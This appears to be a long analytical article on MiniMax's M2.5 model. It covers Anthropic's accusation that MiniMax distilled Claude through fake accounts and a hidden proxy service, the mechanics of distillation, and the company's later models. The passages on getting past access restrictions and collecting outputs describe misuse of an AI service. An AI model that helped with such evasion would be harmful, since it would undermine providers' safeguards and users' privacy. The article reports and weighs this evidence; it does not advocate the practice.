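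MiniMax probably had some access to Claude, because it published its own comparisons of M2.5 with Opus 4.6. But benchmark tests alone are unlikely to explain 13 million requests. If an agent makes 50 requests per issue, four runs of SWE-bench Verified take 100,000 requests, so MiniMax would need 130 tests of that size to reach the total.

Everyday programming could account for more requests. If 300 engineers each made 500 requests a day through a coding agent, they would reach 13 million in about three months. Anthropic says the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, with many variations of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. That pattern would rule out ordinary programming as the main explanation, but the published evidence isn't detailed enough for anyone else to confirm the pattern.

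### What Claude's outputs could teach an agent

In a simple form of distillation, Claude attempts a task, and the company keeps the run if it passes a check. The new model then learns to reproduce the run token by token. Training increases

J(θ) = E [ (1/L) · Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | q, y<ₜ) ]

where yₜ is token t of Claude's run, y<ₜ is everything before that token, and L is the length of the run in tokens. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for CISPO, MiniMax's rule for reinforcement learning. If the run opens a file, finds a bug and then runs the tests, each of those actions becomes more likely in similar situations. The model can also learn how to format tool calls and what to do when a command fails.

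In CISPO, the tokens come instead from the model's own attempts, both good and bad. The model can therefore learn from its own mistakes, including ones Claude would never make. It can also find solutions that Claude wouldn't, so Claude's ability doesn't limit how good the model can get.

But reinforcement learning works poorly when a model almost never succeeds. If a model solves a certain kind of bug once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 0.8% (1 − 0.999⁸). Nearly every group of eight attempts then contains only failures, so training has no successful run to reinforce. If imitating Claude first raises the success rate to 20%, the chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). A fairly small set of examples can therefore make many more tasks useful for reinforcement learning.

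MiniMax needed Claude's runs less by the time it trained M2.5, because M2.1 could already produce successful runs of its own on many coding tasks. Claude's runs would have helped most on tasks that M2.1 nearly always failed.

A company can also use Claude without copying its runs. Anthropic says that distillers may use it to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Anthropic didn't say in which of these ways MiniMax used the 13 million exchanges.

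### How much 13 million exchanges could matter

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, focuses on how much distillation helps. One argument that it helps little is that 13 million exchanges are a tiny part of a modern model's training. If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each exchange, the total would be 26 billion. MiniMax pre-trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 times as many.

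Pre-training is a poor comparison, however, because it mostly gives the model general knowledge and language ability. MiniMax would more likely have used Claude's outputs in later training. If Anthropic counts each request and reply as one exchange, and Forge processed 3 million samples a day (MiniMax says only "millions"), 13 million exchanges would equal about four days of samples, still a small part of a two-month training effort.

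The exchanges could make up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data, but MiniMax hasn't published how much fine-tuning data it used. If each run took 50 exchanges, 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 complete runs, more than one for each of M2.5's roughly 200,000 training environments. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their much smaller model on only 892 runs.

Anthropic later tested distillation and reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it can significantly improve a model's agent work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in that report collected. Anthropic didn't publish the experiments or the size of the gains. The number of exchanges alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the accusation, but there is no public measurement of how much M2.5 gained, if anything.

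### The unnamed teacher models

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* openly describes using distillation for office work, with example runs that came from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". MiniMax used these teachers for all four kinds of office work in its training data: web research, general office documents, finance and spreadsheets, and slides. For slides, it preferred teachers that produced good-looking presentations. It also varied the harness between runs so that the new model wouldn't depend on one arrangement of tools.

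MiniMax doesn't name the teachers. They could include Claude, but they could also be MiniMax's own models or open-weight models whose licences allow this use. The statement therefore neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's accusation. It also describes the whole series, so MiniMax may not have used the same teachers for M2.5.

Anthropic's and MiniMax's accounts overlap only partly. Anthropic accused MiniMax of targeting coding and tool use, but MiniMax mentions no outside teachers in its description of the coding data. Web research and spreadsheet work involve a lot of tool use, so Claude's runs could have been useful there. A list of the teachers and the number of runs from each would make the accusation easier to assess.

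### Replies to the accusation

MiniMax did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Babu's Reuters report, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly. MiniMax doesn't appear to have answered the accusation since.

After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian said that companies across the industry use distillation, and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accepts that distillation is common, and Tian's argument doesn't address the fake accounts or the lack of permission.

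Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books, which makes it easier to accuse the company of a double standard. That criticism is reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether MiniMax used the accounts.

The lack of published evidence is a more direct objection. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had criticised American distillation claims against Moonshot for this reason. They were discussing another company's model, but the same objection applies to the February accusation against MiniMax.

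### The second accusation against MiniMax

In its September report, Anthropic said that MiniMax had built its own proxy service through a shell company, without disclosing the connection. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably set it up to collect people's exchanges with American models and train on them.

This method would differ from the one described in February. MiniMax could record what paying customers asked and how Claude answered, instead of writing its own prompts. The customers would supply realistic tasks, and they might not know that anyone was keeping their conversations.

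Anthropic's evidence for the purpose of the service is indirect. A proxy service in China might offer only American models because customers can already buy Chinese ones directly. MiniMax might also have hidden its ownership because reselling Claude breaks Anthropic's rules, whether or not it kept the conversations. Anthropic didn't name the shell company, give a number of exchanges or say when the service began, so nothing connects the service specifically to M2.5.

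Anthropic gave much more detail about some of the other companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than 11 times MiniMax's total in the February accusation. It also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not MiniMax, of sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers its answers without telling them.

### Government and legal consequences

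OpenAI and Google had reported similar attempts by Chinese companies, according to The Decoder. In February, OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported. In June, Anthropic took its case against Alibaba to US senators, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

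Anthropic presents distillation as a national security problem for two reasons. It argues that the practice lets Chinese companies make up for limited access to advanced chips, so their progress shouldn't count as evidence that export controls have failed. It also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights spreads the danger.

M2.5's poor results in agent safety tests are consistent with the argument about safeguards. But a model can also do badly on such tests because its maker gave it little safety training, whether or not it learned from Claude.

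China's government has also investigated, but over a different concern. In September, its internet regulator questioned executives from several AI companies about claims that they were sending users' data to Claude, according to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026). The regulator then reportedly narrowed the investigation to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Anthropic's response has been mostly technical. It bans accounts, shares information with other companies and the authorities, and can require suspicious users to verify their identity. It also changed Claude to show a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes collected conversations less useful for training. Anthropic didn't list a lawsuit against MiniMax among these measures. The film studios' case against MiniMax in California concerns Hailuo AI, not Claude.

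## Uptake and successors from February to December 2026

### Shares, usage and revenue

MiniMax's shares rose on each of the three trading days after the launch, reaching HK$854.50 on 16 February, more than five times the January offer price. Kwok noted in *BUZZ-China's MiniMax surges to record after M2.5 AI model release* that the Hang Seng Index of large Hong Kong companies had gained only 3.9% since the start of the year. The wider Hong Kong market can't explain MiniMax's rise, though a boom in AI shares might.

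Shares in Zhipu, which had released GLM-5 the day before, rose more than 40% on 12 February and MiniMax's rose about 25%, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS up 40%, MINIMAX-WP up 25%, the chip sector also soared!* The rally extended beyond the two companies with new models, with the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX also gaining 25%.

M2.5 is a better explanation for the rise in MiniMax's shares on 16 February, the first trading day after the company published the weights. MiniMax closed up 25% and Zhipu only 4.7%, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK as optimism over Chinese AI firms* (2026). If Zhipu's gain is typical of the sector, about 20 percentage points of MiniMax's rise had a cause other than the sector's overall gain. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single rival whose own shares had just jumped.

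Average daily token use of the M2 series in February was more than six times the December level, according to Stock Track's *MINIMAX-WP Soars 7.55% in Morning Session on Strong Annual Results*. M2.5 does not account for all of the increase. M2.1 came out on 23 December, so most of the December figure reflects M2, and M2.5 was available for only about two-thirds of February. Token use can also grow much faster than the number of users when people switch from chats to agents.

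In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million, compared with $79.0 million in all of 2025, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*. API access and other services for developers and businesses brought in 63.4% of revenue, whereas a year earlier consumer products had made up nearly 70%. M2.5 was the company's newest language model for only five weeks of that period, so its contribution to revenue is unknown.

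The extra revenue brought in little extra gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing services. MiniMax's gross profit was $20.8 million in the half-year, compared with $20.1 million in all of 2025. Its gross margin was 17.9%, up from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 but below the 25.4% for that full year. Growth in low-priced API access may have lowered the margin. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the half-year and made a net loss of $358 million.

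### M2.7

MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares it with M2.5 on 23 benchmarks, and M2.7 scored higher on all but one. The two models have the same architecture and size, so the gains came from training.

| Benchmark | M2.5 | M2.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Modeling Pro | 33.8 | 57.0 | +23.2 |
| MLE Bench Lite | 51.5 | 66.6 | +15.1 |
| RISE (research on complex websites) | 50.2 | 64.3 | +14.1 |
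| NL2Repo | 26.6 | 39.8 | +13.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.7 | 57.0 | +5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 56.2 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 81.8 | −3.4 |

M2.7 improved most on long tasks where M2.5 had been weak. It barely improved on code repair, where M2.5 was already close to Claude Opus 4.6. The Terminal-Bench gain is less certain than the others because M2.5's score probably came from a different harness.

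MLE Bench Lite tests whether an agent can do machine-learning work by itself. The agent enters 22 past competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics chip for each, and the score is the share in which its entry would have won a medal. MiniMax ran the set three times for each model, making 66 attempts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports only percentages, which correspond to 44 medals for M2.7 and 34 for M2.5.

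MiniMax cared about this skill because it was using M2.7 to help develop M2.7. According to its launch post (MiniMax, 2026), a researcher on its reinforcement learning team discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data, and starts and monitors the run. If a measurement looks wrong, the agent reads the logs, looks for the fault, changes the code or settings and runs a quick test. Researchers step in for the important decisions.

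MiniMax says M2.7 handled 30% to 50% of this workflow. It doesn't explain how it measured that share, or the 30% of the company's tasks that it says M2.5 completed.

MiniMax also had M2.7 improve a coding harness without human help. For more than 100 rounds, the model analyzed failed runs, changed the harness, tested it, and kept or reversed the change. It added a check for agents stuck in a loop and an instruction to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it. It also searched for better sampling settings, such as temperature. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

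Some of that gain may be luck, because the model used test results to decide which changes to keep. If 100 changes had no effect and each measured score had a random error of two points, the best change would still appear to help by about five points. A final test on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes would remove this problem, but MiniMax doesn't mention one. The experiment also changed only the software around the model, not its weights.

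M2.7 was less open than M2.5. MiniMax kept the weights private at first, which VentureBeat took as a sign that Chinese companies were moving towards closed models. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) reports that MiniMax published the weights in April and that demand after the March launch had forced the company to limit use at peak hours.

M2.7's licence is also stricter than M2.5's, because it requires MiniMax's written permission for commercial use. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* still calls it a "Modified MIT License", the term usually used for M2.5's licence.

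### M3 and the end of full attention

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June. It has about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. It accepts text, images and video, and its context window of a million tokens is about five times as long as M2.5's. Full attention would require a great deal of computation at that length. M3 uses it in only three of its 60 layers, and the rest use a method called MiniMax Sparse Attention, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

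*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small component called the index branch quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and each block takes the score of its best token. The layer then performs ordinary attention on just 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the new token. Each new token therefore draws on at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens, however long the context is.

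Choosing the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal can't pass through it to the index branch. MiniMax instead trains the index branch to give high scores to the tokens that the main attention weights heavily. For the first few training steps, the model uses full attention everywhere, because an untrained index branch would pick blocks at random.

The cost formulas in the paper show how the saving grows with the length of the text. If the index branch works with lists of numbers as long as those in the main attention, full attention takes more computation by a factor of

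2G · N / (N + 8,192 · G)

where N is the number of tokens in the context and G is the number of query sets that share one set of keys and values. With G = 16, the factor is 6.4 at 32,768 tokens, 16 at 131,072 and 28.4 at 1,048,576. The last figure matches the reduction that Lai and colleagues report for a million tokens. The factor can never exceed 32 in this example, because the index branch still has to score every earlier token.

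MiniMax had rejected linear attention in M2 partly because the software for it was immature. Sparse attention largely avoids this problem, since it is ordinary attention applied to fewer tokens and can reuse existing software. MiniMax's other reason was that it is hard to measure what a more efficient design loses. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well with sparse attention as with full attention. MiniMax was slightly more cautious in M3's launch post, saying sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities".

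Sparse attention can pick out a relevant block from anywhere in the context, unlike the sliding windows that MiniMax tried for M2. Lai and colleagues also report converting a model trained with full attention to sparse attention almost without loss, which MiniMax had not managed with sliding windows. M2's design was therefore a reasonable choice among the methods MiniMax had in 2025, but M3 shows that the M2 experiments were evidence against particular shortcuts, not against efficient attention in general.

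M3's score of 66.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is hard to compare with M2.5's 51.7, which is from version 2.0. The SWE-bench Pro scores are easier to compare if MiniMax kept the test conditions the same. M2.5 scored 55.4, M2.7 scored 56.2 and M3 scored 59.0.

M3's launch went badly, largely because of pricing and plan changes rather than its design. According to TMTPost, M3 initially cost about twice as much as M2.7, and MiniMax switched its Coding Plan to per-token billing and closed some cheap plans to new customers. After complaints, MiniMax apologised on 5 June and offered compensation. A week after the launch, it cut M3's API price by about half.

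Sources differ on M3's licence terms. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* lists a "Non-Commercial MiniMax License". The model directory LabIndex describes a community licence that allows commercial use with attribution but requires written authorisation for companies with annual revenue above $20 million. MiniMax may have changed the terms after the release, but either version is stricter than M2.5's.

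### M3.1 Flash and M4

MiniMax returned to low prices on 19 October with M3.1 Flash, which costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The output price is half of M2.5's at launch. MiniMax says M3.1 Flash typically generates more than 170 tokens per second, compared with about 100 for the fast version of M2.5. The model is the same size as M3, but MiniMax replaced the last three full-attention layers with sparse ones and stored many of the parameters at lower precision, according to iFeng's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026).

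MiniMax's shares peaked at HK$1,330 in March, after M2.7, and fell 15.7% on the day of M3's release. On 25 November they touched HK$86.80, more than 93% below the peak. TMTPost warns against blaming M3 for the whole fall. In July, holders of about 48.9% of the company's shares became free to sell them, and investors were becoming more sceptical of AI companies' valuations.

M4 followed on 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and a million-token context window. MiniMax says M4 came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 scores, though it remains behind the best foreign closed models, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). This comparison counts M4 as an open model, although its weights aren't out yet. MiniMax plans to publish them after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according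 to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). MiniMax published M2.5's weights within two days of that model's launch.

In the M4 announcement, MiniMax discusses its shortage of computing power at length. It names the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is scarce in China, as a primary constraint. This memory holds a record of every token in a model's context, so a few users with long contexts can fill it even when the chip has computing capacity to spare.

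M4 uses a new version of sparse attention in all 68 layers, which cuts the record for each token to a quarter of its previous size. MiniMax then moves most of the record to ordinary solid-state drives and keeps only the index and the most frequently used blocks in fast memory. Because drives are slow, M4 identifies the blocks the next layer will need and loads them while the current layer is still computing.

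MiniMax uses these methods to run M4 on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head. It reports three times as much output per chip from M4 on Huawei's 950DT as from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, at 100 tokens per second per user. Because both the models and the chips differ, this is mainly evidence that M4 runs efficiently. The Chinese chips serve the finished model, and MiniMax did not complete its training on them, according to National Business Daily's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). They could still have helped with reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating attempts, but MiniMax doesn't break down its training by chip.

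The shares rose 19% on 3 December, before the evening announcement, and another 17% the next day. They closed at HK$155.40, still below the January offer price.

### M2.5 in December 2026

MiniMax no longer promotes M2.5. Its website menu still listed the model beside M2.7 and M3 in September, but listed only M4, M3.1 Flash and M3 in December. The API may still accept requests for M2.5, and anyone with the weights can keep running it.

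Researchers also still use M2.5. *FastAFD* (2026), a November study of when it is worth running a model's attention and feed-forward stages on separate chips, includes it in its experiments. For someone who already runs M2.5, M2.7 is the obvious replacement because it needs the same hardware and does better on nearly every test. M2.5's main remaining advantage is its licence. M3 would need about 428 gigabytes of memory if stored at the same precision as M2, too much for the 256-gigabyte Mac Studio that Willison had in mind.

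The table compares M2.5 with the later designs. M2.7 has the same design as M2.5, and M3's price is from after the June cut.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers with full attention | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 62 of 62 | $1.20 |
| M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 3 of 60 | $1.20 |
| M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 0 of 60 | $0.60 |
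| M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 0 of 68 | $3.10 |

MiniMax kept prices low in M2.5's successors but increased the number of parameters they use per token. M3.1 Flash uses more than twice as many as M2.5, yet its output costs half as much, so the company now relies more on attention that needs less compute and on more efficient use of chips. M4 costs more than M2.5 did, but its price rose much less than its active parameter count. It uses 2.4% of its parameters on each token, compared with 4% for M2.5.
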